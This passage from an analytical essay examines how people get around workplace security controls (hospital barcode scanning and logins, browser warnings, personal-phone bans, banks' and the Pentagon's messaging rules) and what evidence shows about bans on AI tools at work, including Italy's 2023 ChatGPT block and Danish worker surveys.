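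*Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, the plan for a later Dutch study, reports that other nurses fixed copies of patients' barcodes to their computer carts, or scanned the medicines for several patients in advance and carried them all on one cart. Unlike a skipped scan, these workarounds can produce a false confirmation. If a nurse scans the copy on the cart and then walks to the wrong bed, the system and the record both show the right patient, so a colleague who reads the record later has no reason to check again.

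Disguised observers in the Dutch study followed nurses in four hospitals between 2014 and 2016. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* uses their data to look for what makes workarounds more likely. The observers watched 272 nurses give 5,793 doses. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a review of ways to reduce medication errors, reports that at least one workaround occurred in 62.7% of those doses. The American figure of 10.3% is much lower, but it counts overridden alerts, and scanning the wrong piece of paper sets off no alert. The hospitals and definitions also differ, so the two figures do not show that Dutch nurses use workarounds six times as often.

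Both figures measure workarounds, not injuries. In a 2018 paper on the Dutch observations, van der Veen and colleagues found that the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when a nurse had used a workaround. The workarounds may not have caused all of the difference, since a missing barcode or a hectic shift could lead to both a workaround and an error.

A comparison with nurses who scanned properly doesn't show what happens without scanners, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to buy them. *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration* (Poon et al., 2010) compared wards at a Boston hospital with and without barcode scanning and electronic medication records. Excluding doses given at the wrong time, nurses made errors in 11.5% of doses without the system and 6.8% with it. Staff elsewhere often get around this control, but at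 that hospital it reduced these errors by about 40%.

The evidence on computer logins is less reassuring. Koppel, Smith and colleagues used interviews and observation in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015). Clinicians shared passwords to open the same patients' charts quickly, and kept "shadow notes" outside the official record. Healthcare Innovation's *Study Finds Healthcare Workers Frequently Circumvent Computer Security Controls* reports that writing passwords down was also widespread.

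Hospital computers often log users out after a period of inactivity, or when a sensor detects nobody there. Doctors have put a Styrofoam cup over the sensor to keep the session open, according to *Security Circumvention*, an economic analysis of such workarounds by Dey, Ghoshal and Lahiri. The paper also cites a report that clinicians in some hospitals leave a session logged in for the next colleague as a professional courtesy.

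A login is supposed to keep unauthorised people out of a patient's record and show who wrote what in it, and a session left open defeats both purposes. It can also endanger patients, because the next doctor to use the computer may order a drug on the previous patient's chart, under a colleague's name. Koppel and colleagues did not measure how often such things happen. But an automatic logout that delays urgent treatment is also a safety problem, and the clinicians' side of the argument is in the paper's subtitle, "You Want My Password or a Dead Patient?"

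NIST no longer recommends periodic password changes, but its 2025 guidelines still recommend that systems needing the highest level of assurance log users out after at most 15 minutes without activity. That limit may be sensible for a laptop in a hotel, but less so for a shared computer on a busy hospital ward.

### Browser warnings

Certificate warnings are nearly always false alarms, and Herley's account of them suggests that people would ignore browser warnings altogether. Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested this in *Alice in Warningland*, using data on more than 25 million warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox to count how often users clicked through to the website anyway.

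| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may contain malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a phishing page | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users obeyed the warnings about malware and phishing, which are also more often right. Users of the two browsers visited much the same websites with certificate problems, yet Chrome's users clicked through the warnings more than twice as often.

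Firefox users had to click three times to get past the warning, while Chrome users had to click only once. Firefox also remembered the user's decision by default, but Chrome showed the warning again on every visit to the same site, so its users had more practice at dismissing it. The two browsers also attract different people, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

*Experimenting at Scale with Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Reeder and colleagues, 2014) gives a better answer. It reports about 130,000 responses from Chrome users who were shown different versions of the certificate warning. Adding a picture of a police officer, a criminal or a traffic light made little difference. Using a copy of Firefox's design reduced click-through from about 68% to about 56%. This is only around a third of the gap between the browsers, so the other explanations could account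 for the rest.

A year later, in *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues rewrote the warning in plainer language and changed its layout. They made the button for returning to safety prominent and moved the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". They had hoped users would understand the new warning. On the whole users did not, but the share who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points. The researchers attributed the increase to "opinionated design", their term for a layout that makes the safe choice the obvious one.

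None of these studies counted stolen passwords, however, so they don't show whether the people who turned back avoided any harm. If Herley is right about the false alarms, a more persuasive certificate warning mostly keeps people away from harmless pages.

A 2012 internet standard called HTTP Strict Transport Security deals with part of this problem by removing the user's choice. A website can use it to tell browsers to connect only over an encrypted connection. If the site's certificate is then faulty, the browser shows an error with no option to continue. The website's owner loses visitors if the certificate lapses and so has a strong reason to keep it in order, which makes false alarms less common.

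Users can get around even this block. Chrome's developers built in a secret phrase that lets anyone who types it continue past the error, and they had to change the phrase after too many people learned it. A user can also try a different browser, which may never have received the site's instruction. But both take more knowledge and effort than clicking a button, and most users will give up.

NIST has applied a similar idea to logins. Some systems used to show one code on the computer and another on the user's phone, and ask the user to approve the login if the two matched. Users approved without comparing them, and attackers exploited this by sending repeated requests until the user approved one to make them stop. NIST's 2025 guidelines no longer accept this method. The user now has to transfer the code from one device to the other, for example by typing it in, which nobody can do without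 looking at it. Designers of permission prompts for AI agents also have to keep users from approving requests without checking them.

### When a stricter control backfires

Some people got around the control in all of these cases, but that alone doesn't make a control harmful. Dey and colleagues use a simple economic model to show when bypassing does make it harmful. In their model, a control that everybody obeyed would prevent a loss of 1. If a share *s* of users bypass it, and µ measures how much damage the bypassing does, the control is worth 1 − µ*s*, so it does more harm than good when µ*s* exceeds 1.

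This is the same break-even test, but it uses the share of people who bypass the control instead of the share of use that continues. In the model, *s* depends on each user's choice. Users weigh the gain from bypassing the control against the risks, including possible punishment and any guilt about harming the organisation, and bypass it if they expect a net gain. The key assumption is that these net gains are spread evenly over a range whose midpoint is below zero, so the average user is slightly better off obeying.

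An organisation can respond with enforcement, which lowers everyone's net gain, or with training. Training in this model does not change the average. It corrects people's mistaken beliefs and so brings them closer to the average, which reduces the number who wrongly think that bypassing is worthwhile. With enforcement at level *y* and training at level *x*, the share who bypass is

*s* = ½ + (1 + *x*)(*c* − *y*) / 2α

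where *c* is the average net gain without enforcement and α is how far people's net gains spread on either side of it without training. In their diagrams Dey and colleagues use *c* = −⅓, α = 2 and µ = 3. The table applies the formula to those values, before subtracting what the training and enforcement themselves cost.

| Training (*x*) | Enforcement (*y*) | Share who bypass | Value of the control |
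|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 42% | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 33% | 0 |
| 0 | ⅓ | 33% | 0 |
| 1 | ⅓ | 17% | 0.50 |

Without training or enforcement, the new control increases losses by a quarter. Either measure alone only returns losses to their original level, but together they prevent half the loss, so in the model it is better to combine them. If both are too expensive, the best choice is not to introduce the control. At intermediate costs, the organisation does best to introduce it and tolerate some bypassing. *Circumventing Circumvention* (Dey, Ghoshal and Lahiri, 2022) presents a later version of the model and gives reasons to tolerate some bypassing even when training and enforcement are cheap.

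The case for training depends heavily on the assumption that the average user is better off obeying. Suppose the control is so burdensome that the average user gains by bypassing it, with *c* at +⅓. Without training or enforcement, 58% of users bypass it. Training at level 1 raises that to 67%, because people who had overestimated the risk of bypassing learn that it is worth their while. Dey and colleagues exclude this case because they consider a control that most people want to bypass to be of little value. But staff in the interview studies described several such rules that their employers had introduced anyway.

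The model also covers only one control at a time, so it leaves out any effect on compliance with other rules. Its numbers are illustrative. Whether a stricter rule backfires depends mostly on µ, which nobody has measured for a typical workplace control.

The three cases suggest what makes µ large. A user who clicks through a browser warning is about as exposed as one who saw no warning, and an edited password is about as easy to guess as an unchanged one. In both cases µ is roughly 1 or less, so the control can waste people's time but will hardly make them less secure. As the break-even test suggests, a control backfires only if the workaround adds a danger of its own. The barcode on the cart does, because it produces a false record that other staff rely on. In another example, from Dey and colleagues, an employer blocks certain websites and staff reach them through an outside VPN service.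 They face the same risks from the websites as before, plus whatever the VPN operator does with their traffic.

Bypassing was also hard to detect in the password and hospital cases. The university's system counted an old password with a new digit as a new password, and the hospital's system counted a scan of the copy on the cart as a normal scan. Browsers, by contrast, recorded each click past a warning, so their makers could test several designs and keep the one that worked.

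They also had an easier task. Somebody who turns back from a suspicious website can usually do without it or find another, but the nurse still has to give the patient the medicine, and the employee still has to log in. Blocking their workarounds outright would also stop their work, unless somebody first supplied a barcode that scans or a quicker way to log in.

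## What happened when employers banned personal phones and unapproved apps?

Employers can redesign their own password forms and barcode scanners when people get around them, but they don't own their employees' personal phones. From about 2007, employees increasingly worked on phones and apps their employers had not chosen, and many employers banned them. Many large companies later allowed personal phones under certain conditions. Banks and the US military kept their bans on private messaging apps, and some of their most senior people continued to break them.

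### Personal phones after 2007

Before the iPhone, employees who read work email on a phone usually used a BlackBerry that their company had bought and could lock or erase from a central server. The first iPhone, released in June 2007, had no comparable controls, and the research firm Gartner advised companies not to support it. In 2008 Apple added a way to erase a lost phone remotely, and in 2010 it added fuller central management. Until then, employers that wanted company data only on phones they could control had little choice but to ban iPhones for work.

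The best-known figures on whether staff would obey such bans come from Fortinet, a company that sells network security equipment. In 2012 it surveyed more than 3,800 employees in their twenties in 15 countries and territories, and 36% said they had broken or would break a ban on using their own devices for work. A year later it surveyed 3,200 graduates aged 21 to 32 in 20 countries, all of whom owned a smartphone, tablet or laptop, and 51% said the same. The two samples differed in age range, countries and probably education, so the increase may not reflect the sharp rise in defiance that Fortinet reported. Both surveys covered only young workers, and Fortinet had a commercial reason to publicise disobedience.

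Even taken at face value, the surveys do not show that bans were useless. If 51% of use continued under a ban, hidden use would have to be nearly twice as harmful as open use (1/0.51 = 1.96) before the ban did more harm than good. This calculation assumes that the share of use that would continue equals the share of people who said they would defy a ban. The true share of use could be higher, since the heaviest users are probably also the most defiant, or lower, since some people who said they would defy a ban might not.

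In the 2013 survey, 14 per cent of respondents also said they would not tell their employer if someone compromised a personal device they used for work. This could make hidden use more harmful, because an employer who doesn't hear about a break-in can't cut off the device or change the passwords. But the survey did not compare workplaces with and without bans, and these people might have kept quiet either way.

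### From a ban to a condition

The chipmaker Intel formally began letting staff use their own phones for work in January 2010, after its security team had agreed terms with the legal and personnel departments. Employees with better-protected devices got more access. By 2012, Intel reported that the scheme included 23,500 personal devices, which saved their users an average of 57 minutes a day, or about 5 million hours a year in total.

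The annual figure is roughly 23,500 devices multiplied by 57 minutes and about 225 working days, so its accuracy depends on the 57 minutes. Employees estimated that number themselves, and those who joined the scheme were presumably the ones who expected to gain from it. Intel's figures show that a large company could run such a scheme, but not how much time it saved or whether Intel lost less data than it would have under a ban.

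IBM's chief information officer, Jeanette Horan, described the company's experience to *MIT Technology Review* in 2012. About 40,000 of IBM's 400,000 employees had company BlackBerrys. Another 80,000 reached its internal network through other phones and tablets, including some they had bought themselves. When IBM surveyed several hundred employees, many did not know that popular apps could be a security risk. Some forwarded work email to private accounts.

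IBM continued to allow personal phones, but before one could connect, the IT department switched off services such as Apple's iCloud and the voice assistant Siri and set up the phone so that IBM could erase it remotely. The company also banned the file-sharing service Dropbox and offered its own replacement. Horan said that the scheme had not saved IBM any money, because supporting so many kinds of device created extra work.

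Employers enforced the conditions through *device management*. An employee who wants work email on a personal phone installs a profile that lets the employer's server check and change certain settings. The server can require a passcode and encryption, and it does not send email to a phone that fails to meet the requirements. The employee can refuse the profile, but then gets no work email on the phone. The company no longer has to find out who is using a personal phone, because every phone has to get the data from the company's server.

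Early schemes that allowed personal phones at work gave employers considerable power over their employees' property. In *Rajaee v. Design Tech Homes*, a Texas case decided in 2014, an employer remotely erased a departing salesman's iPhone, including his family photographs and personal contacts. He sued under two federal computer laws and lost. Such a scheme gives employees a good reason not to join, which is a problem if it is meant to bring hidden use into the open.

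Phone makers then separated work use from personal use. In 2015, Google introduced *work profiles* for Android, which keep work apps and their data in a separate compartment. On a personally owned phone, the employer manages the compartment and can delete it, but cannot read or erase anything outside it. Apple added a similar arrangement in 2019. These changes considerably reduced the loss of privacy, although employees still have to trust what the employer tells them about what it can read and erase.

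Bring-your-own-device (BYOD) policies also shifted some of the cost to employees. Companies that banned personal phones had to buy phones for any staff they wanted to have them, while under BYOD employees bought their own and companies paid for the management software and support. In *Cochran v. Schwan's Home Service* (2014), a California appeal court held that an employer who requires staff to make work calls on their own mobile phones must reimburse a reasonable share of the bill, even if the calls cost the employee nothing extra.

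### BeyondCorp

After attackers broke into Google in 2009, the company began to rebuild its internal systems so that being in the office gave employees no extra access. Most companies at the time trusted any computer inside the office network, so an attacker who got in could reach a great deal. *BeyondCorp* (2014), by Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer, describes Google's design.

Google keeps an inventory of the devices it manages and gives each one a digital certificate that identifies it. When an employee opens an internal application, whether from the office or a café, the request goes first to a proxy, a server that stands in front of the application. The proxy identifies the person and the device. A separate system then grants or denies access to the application, taking into account the person's job and the device's condition. A laptop that has missed important security updates can lose access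 to sensitive applications until someone updates it.

Ward and Beyer's BeyondCorp design allowed only managed devices to reach Google's corporate applications, although it is sometimes described as the opposite of a device ban. Google kept its strict rule against unmanaged laptops and made it enforceable, but stopped requiring employees to be in the office or on a VPN. Because the system worked from anywhere, employees had less reason to get around it.

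Google took years to build this system. Osborn and colleagues' *Design to Deployment at Google* (2016) reported that the system's device inventory combined data from more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day. If two databases disagree about who owns a laptop, the system may lock out someone who has done nothing wrong. Smaller organisations can now buy similar products, but they still need to know which devices they have. Google's papers describe how it carried out the change but don't compare break-ins before and after.

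Controls of this kind also become much less effective once an employee copies data outside the company's systems. At the Dutch firm that van Acken and colleagues studied, the company managed both laptops and phones, and a phone without its management software could not connect. Employees had to type in a justification to install extra software, and the firm regularly compared what people used with a list of forbidden programs. The researchers still found every type of shadow IT they asked about, including cloud services, across departments and ranks. Controls on a laptop no longer govern a file once an employee has uploaded it to a private cloud account.

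### The British advice against punishment

*Shadow IT*, guidance that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in July 2023, addresses this remaining use. The centre says it rarely comes from malice. Staff may lack storage space, a way to share files with an outside partner, or an approved messaging tool that does what they need. Sometimes the process for requesting a better tool is too slow, and some people do not realise that their own choice carries a risk.

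The NCSC distinguishes shadow IT from BYOD by whether the organisation has some control over the data. The organisation cannot tell whether an unknown service is harmless or a critical risk. The service may, for example, have no backups or lack the second login step that protects the official system.

Simon B, a researcher at the centre, announced the guidance in a post titled *Spotlight on shadow IT*. The post tells organisations that discover shadow IT not to reprimand staff, because punishing one person will stop colleagues from talking about their own unapproved tools. The organisation will then know even less about its risks.

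Neither document measures this effect. The interviews by Kirlappos and colleagues give the argument some support, since employees described many workarounds after the head of security had promised not to follow up. But he made that promise once, to researchers, and a standing policy of never punishing anyone could also encourage more people to break the rule. The advice makes most sense where the organisation depends on staff to tell it what they are using, because an employer who can see the use anyway loses less by punishing it.

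The NCSC recommends removing the reasons for the workaround instead of punishing people for it. Organisations should avoid unnecessary restrictions, such as blocking all outside collaboration through cloud storage, and answer requests for new tools quickly. They should be able to give people early access to an unusual service with some controls, and tighten them later if necessary. If staff have already put data into an unapproved service, the organisation can move the data to a supported one.

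The guidance also covers technical tools for finding unknown devices. An organisation that finds one can remove it, enrol it in device management or adopt it as an official device. The centre warns that enrolling many kinds of device is a lot of work for a large organisation, much as IBM had found. In 2026 the centre extended its advice to unapproved AI tools.

### Messaging on Wall Street

Financial regulators took nearly the opposite approach to a similar problem. US securities firms must keep copies of messages about their business so that investigators can find out who told whom what. A firm can only keep messages sent through systems it can copy, so banks told staff to discuss business only on approved channels. Business messages sent elsewhere, such as on WhatsApp, became known as "off-channel communications".

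In December 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined JPMorgan's securities business $125 million. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), the firm admitted that from at least January 2018 to November 2020 its employees often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and that it kept none of those records. The practice was firm-wide and was not hidden inside the firm. Managing directors and other senior supervisors, whose job included enforcing the policy against it, did it too.

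That is close to what Gouldner called mock bureaucracy. The no-smoking rule at his gypsum plant also came from outside, from an insurance company, and workers obeyed it when the company's inspector visited. At JPMorgan, the outside party was the SEC, which needed the records that the rule was meant to produce. It had sent the firm subpoenas and document requests in numerous investigations during those years, and JPMorgan had often not searched its employees' phones. The firm acknowledged that this had delayed the SEC's access to evidence and sometimes prevented it permanently. Financial Planning's *JPMorgan bosses addicted to WhatsApp fuel $200 million in fines* reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, fined the bank another $75 million.

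The two regulators then penalized firms across the rest of the industry. In 2022, sixteen firms paid $1.1 billion, according to Finance Magnates, with Barclays, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and UBS among those paying $125 million each. In a later round, 26 firms paid $393 million. The SEC counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since its 2022 fiscal year, an average of about $24 million per action. The CFTC's separate penalties had passed $1 billion by August 2023.

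Neither the SEC and CFTC nor the banks could watch every banker's phone, but a bank facing a $125 million fine will spend a lot on monitoring. JPMorgan had to hire a compliance consultant to review how it preserved messages from personal devices and dealt with employees who broke the policy. British banks, whose own regulator was taking an interest, barred personal devices for business, issued company phones and bought more sophisticated monitoring, according to the law firm Ashurst.

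### Did the bankers stop?

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked 11 wholesale banks about off-channel messages and published the results in August 2025. A-Team Insight's *FCA Off-Channel Comms Survey Reveals 41% Senior-Level Incidents* reports that eight of the banks disclosed 178 breaches of their own policies over the previous 12 months, an average of about 22 each.

This is a very small number for large banks. At JPMorgan, before the fines, even a single team would almost certainly have sent more. The new phones and the fear of punishment may have ended most of the practice, or the banks may have found only a small part of it. Monitoring software can search messages on company systems, including for hints that a conversation is about to move elsewhere, but it can't read a private phone. If two colleagues agree over lunch to use Signal, there is no message on company systems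 for the software to detect.

The number of reported breaches does not by itself show which explanation is right, because it rises with better monitoring and falls with better behaviour. A bank that reports no breaches may have obedient staff or poor detection. The FCA's *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications* also cautions that a breach of a bank's policy may not break the FCA's rules, so a bank with a strict policy will report more breaches than a lenient one whose staff behave the same way.

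The FCA found breaches at every grade, and 41% involved someone at director grade or above, so senior staff were still breaking the rules. The figure is not enough to establish that they are the worst offenders, as is often assumed. That would also require knowing their share of the staff and of conversations with clients, and how closely each grade is monitored. The FCA concluded that banks should work on improving behaviour as well as on detection.

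*SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* (Jarvis, 2025) reports that experts thought the penalties in the United States had increased firms' efforts to comply. That seems very likely, but effort is easier to observe than its result. A firm can count the phones it has issued and the staff it has trained without knowing how many conversations still take place on personal phones or unapproved apps.

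Two checks would better show whether bankers obeyed a ban. A client may also have a copy of a banker's messages, so a regulator that obtains the client's messages in an unrelated case could check whether the bank has them too. A bank could also check whether traffic on its approved channels rose when it banned the others, as it should have if bankers moved their conversations there. If traffic stayed flat, either the conversations had stopped or they were continuing on private phones. Neither the FCA's counts nor the SEC's penalties include such a comparison.

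### Enforcement since 2025

The American campaign slowed when the SEC's leadership changed in 2025. That October, ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported that the SEC and FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, were still issuing fines for texting, but much more slowly. Some firms that had settled early asked for the easier terms that later firms got, but the SEC refused, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

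In April 2026, in its results for the 2025 fiscal year, the SEC (2026) wrote that its off-channel cases had identified no direct harm to investors and produced no benefit for them. It called these cases, along with some about crypto firms and securities dealers, a misallocation of resources. Nicodemus (2026) reports in *Compliance Week* that Commissioner Mark Uyeda told investment advisers the SEC would no longer prioritize off-channel cases that involved no other violation.

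The SEC's statements of 2021 and 2026 can both be true because they concern different harms. In 2021 it complained that missing messages had hindered its investigations, and in 2026 it complained that nobody had shown that investors lost money because of the missing messages. If a banker's use of WhatsApp kept the SEC from proving a fraud, its files would not record that fraud as harm from WhatsApp. Still, after 95 cases one might expect at least a few examples of such losses, and it is reasonable to put the burden of producing them on those who want to keep imposing fines of this size.

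Industry groups representing firms that paid the fines, or might have to, have asked for a narrower rule. SIFMA (2025), the trade group for securities firms, argued in a letter to the SEC that the settlements showed how hard the existing rule was to follow. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, made a similar request for investment advisers in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026) and called the earlier penalties "vastly disproportionate".

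One of their complaints, understandably, is that the rule for brokers is vague. It covers messages about a firm's "business as such", and it isn't obvious whether a text saying "running late, start without me" qualifies. Because of that doubt and the risk of a fine, a cautious firm bans everything, and its staff then break the policy several times a day with trivial messages. By July 2026 the SEC had two recordkeeping proposals on its agenda for October, one of them intended to clarify or remove the phrase, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). A narrower rule would immediately reduce the number of breaches, even if staff sent just as many messages.

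### Signal at the Pentagon

The US Defense Department also prohibits its staff from handling non-public information on messaging services it does not control, even if they appear secure. On 15 March 2025, two to four hours before American air strikes in Yemen, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used his personal phone to send the aircraft types and strike times to a group chat on Signal, a commercial encrypted messaging app. The chat's 19 members included a journalist invited by mistake.

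The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) investigated at the request of the Senate Armed Services Committee and found that some of the information Hegseth sent matched an email that the military command had classified as secret. Hegseth replied that he had the authority to declassify it and that nothing he sent would have endangered the troops or the mission. The Inspector General accepted that he had the authority, but concluded that he had broken the department's messaging policy and created a risk to the pilots. The strikes went ahead and the enemy did not use the information, so the finding of risk concerns what could have happened.

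The chat also left the official record incomplete. Federal law requires an official who uses a private account to forward a complete copy to an official one within 20 days. The department could give investigators only part of the conversation because someone had set the messages to delete automatically, so the DoD Office of Inspector General had to rely on the version published by *The Atlantic*. Banks face the same difficulty with private phones. If the journalist had not been in the chat, investigators might never have known to ask for the messages.

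A second evaluation, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), reviewed seven earlier reports and found that the problem extended well beyond one official. Senior leaders repeated the rules in several memoranda between 2016 and 2023, but staff in very different jobs still broke them, often for reasons that another memorandum would not have changed.

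| Where | What staff did | Causes the Inspector General found |
|---|---|---|
| Home working at the start of the pandemic | Used unauthorised video apps and their own laptops, printers and phones | Parts of the department were not ready for so many people to work from home |
| Regional commands working with foreign partners | Used outside messaging systems | Official tools did not meet all their needs, and partners had trouble using them |
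| A site in Romania moving equipment to Ukraine | Sent official information from personal devices | Staff lacked suitable equipment and guidance on what was classified |
| Department mobile phones | Used unapproved messaging apps | There was no comprehensive policy on phones and apps, and training was inadequate |

In the last case, some parts of the department offered risky messaging apps through the app stores on its own phones, even though department policy prohibited staff from using those apps for official business. An employee could reasonably have taken an app's presence in the store as permission to use it for work.

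The Inspector General recommended that the department provide messaging tools that work on mobile devices, handle both classified and unclassified information, reach foreign partners, keep records and are easy to use. The department's chief information officer partially agreed, pointing to existing tools but acknowledging that they did not fully meet the regional commands' need to exchange secure messages with allies. The process for requesting an exception was also unclear. A 2023 memorandum gave the department's chief information security officer the final decision on exceptions, but the March 2025 version of the policy left that procedure out.

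A better tool would probably have helped the team in Romania, but it is much less clear that one would have changed Hegseth's behaviour. He spent the day of the strikes in a secure room at his home, where, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General, he had several secure ways to give the other officials the same updates. DefenseScoop's *Watchdog wants defense CIO to supply evidence of improvements in ‘Signalgate’ aftermath* (2025) reports that investigators also heard of further Signal chats in which he allegedly discussed official business, and learned that an aide had arranged for him to control his personal phone from inside his secure office. The conversation was already taking place on Signal, so a secure line was of limited use for joining it.

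Some people may also prefer an unofficial app because it keeps no official record. In 2021 the Inspector General found that the director of the Defense Digital Service, a technology team in the department, had used an unauthorised app and condoned its use by his staff. Four of his 11 subordinates said there was a perception that the app was used to avoid freedom-of-information and record-keeping rules. A perception is weak evidence of motive, but people who want to avoid keeping records will not be satisfied by an approved app that stores every message.

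Employers could control phones more easily than conversations, in large part because an employee who wants company email on a personal phone has to get it from the company, which can set conditions. Two people who want to talk don't need anything from their employer. The employer can make the approved channel more convenient, but it can't force private conversations through its own server. Similarly, *managed settings* can restrict an AI agent running under a company account but not one on an employee's private account.

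Of the 48 recommendations in the seven earlier reports, 22 were still open in September 2025, including several on training and on removing unauthorised apps. The DoD Office of Inspector General also asked the department to find out how many of its people used outside messaging services for official business. The office responsible for intelligence and security replied that it could not, partly because of privacy and the limits of its authority. It offered instead to do a narrower risk assessment and to add two questions to a department-wide data request tentatively planned for 2027. These would ask whether leaders and supervisors knew if their staff were using such services, and whether they had done anything about it, including permitting it. The Inspector General rejected this as too little and too late, and pointed out that established methods exist for estimating how many people break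 a rule. A supervisor who admits to knowing about the practice is likely to be asked why it continued, which gives many supervisors a reason to avoid finding out.

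## Do bans on AI tools at work reduce their use or hide it?

An employer can block AI chatbots on its own laptops, but it can't stop employees from opening one in the browser on their own phones and retyping a question. Many employers still restricted ChatGPT after OpenAI released it in November 2022, because they worried about confidential data and wrong answers.

The best test of a workplace ban on AI tools would be to impose it on randomly chosen workplaces and compare their AI use with that of workplaces without the ban. No researcher appears to have done this. The closest substitute comes from 2023, when a whole country lost access to ChatGPT for a month.

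### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority suddenly blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The authority lifted the block in late April after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the block to study programmers. They took public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, which timestamps every edit. Their sample covered more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, from Monday to Thursday in the week before the block and the week after. They subtracted the change in the other three countries from the change in Italy to cancel out anything that affected all four equally, such as the approach of Easter.

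*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of the study finished within three weeks of the block, reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. That figure covers only software releases by developers who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4% of these developers made a release on a given day, and the broader measures of output showed no significant change.

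The 2024 paper replaces that version and uses a larger sample. It finds no significant change in Italian programmers' overall output, although they were about a third less likely to close an issue, which is a bug report or request on a project's to-do list. Less experienced users, defined rather crudely as those who opened their accounts since 2017, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days. Project owners also accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code or distracting them, but their data can't show which.

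*Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the same block, found that productivity in Italy immediately fell by 8.7%. Estimates range from a halving of releases to a small gain for beginners, partly because the studies measured different things. Relying on any one of them to judge how a ban affects output would be unwise.

The evidence that people looked for a way around the block is more consistent. Kreitmeir and Raschky used other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without the block. VPNs can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day after the block, searches were 52 points above the estimate on Google's scale of 0 to 100. The difference faded over the next three days, as one would expect if people found a VPN that worked and stopped looking. Use of Tor bridges, which are hidden entrances to a network that conceals a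 user's location, rose by about 9% over the week.

These figures cover all Italian internet users and don't show how many got back into ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use itself. They point out that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on company devices, so much of the evasion probably took place on private computers and home networks. For an employer, that could be worse than open use, because work moves from a company laptop to a machine the company knows nothing about.

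Evasion also makes the measured effect of losing access smaller than the real one. If a quarter of the programmers in *Beyond Code* had kept their access and worked as before, the average fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of 11.6% among those who actually lost it.

The Italian block took away the service without threatening users, whereas an employer's ban usually threatens users but leaves the service available on any private phone. Programmers in Italy could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's models. The episode shows that some people start looking for a workaround within one working day, but it does not give a value for *v*, the share of use that continues under a ban.

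### Employers' rules in Denmark

Surveys of workers in Denmark come closer to ordinary workplace rules. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard worked with the national statistics office to invite 115,000 people in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. About 25,000 gave complete answers in late 2024. Unlike in most surveys of AI use, the researchers could check the sample against official records of age, earnings and wealth.

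By then, only about 6% of these workers said their employer prohibited chatbots. Another 21% said their employer allowed them, and 43% said it encouraged them. Outright bans remained mainly in work that involves sensitive data or requires great accuracy, such as financial advice and law.

Where employers encouraged chatbots, 83% of workers had used one for their job, compared with 47% where employers did not. Only about a tenth of the workers in the second group were under a ban, so the 47% does not measure use under bans. The group also includes people whose employer allowed chatbots without promoting them and people whose employer had no policy.

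The tenth of the group under a ban is too small for the average to show whether they used chatbots. The average would be 47% if none of them had used one and about 53% of the rest had, or if all of them had and about 41% of the rest had. Both of those rates for the rest of the group are believable.

The surveys provide more evidence about what happens when an employer offers an approved way to use AI tools. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a 2026 revision, Humlum and Vestergaard distinguish between the employers' measures.

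| What the employer did | Had used a chatbot at work | Used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | about 40% | about 7% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

The first row shows how much AI use a workplace can have even if the employer does nothing to promote it. The second row suggests that approving a tool can attract many new users, which complicates the case for replacing a ban with an approved tool.

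In the invented example for the break-even test, the approved route lost its advantage over the ban if new users added 1.2 times the original use. In Denmark, the rise in use from 40% to 93% would add about 1.3 times the original number of users, and the rise in daily use from 7% to 28% would add three times the original number of daily users. If total use grew as much as daily use did, the approved route would beat the ban only if each approved use did less than about 0.16 times the harm of an original use, compared with the 0.3 assumed in the example. The test leaves out the work that new users would get done, but an employer who offers an approved chatbot still needs to make it considerably safer than the private accounts it replaces.

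This probably overstates the effect of approval, because employers who promote chatbots may be the ones whose staff had most use for them. Humlum and Vestergaard compared similar workers in the same occupation and accounted for their tasks and the size and productivity of their firms. They got similar results when they used co-workers' reports of the employer's policy. But employers did not set their policies at random, so these checks may not remove all of the bias.

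Approval also changes who uses the tools. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), based on the first Danish survey, found that women and lower-paid workers were less likely to have used ChatGPT and that younger workers had taken it up faster. In the next survey, the gap in use between men and women was about 12 percentage points when employers didn't encourage it and 5 points when they did. Workers who use the tools without approval are therefore not a random sample of the staff, although the surveys don't show whether they are more or less careful than their colleagues.

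### What surveys of shadow AI count

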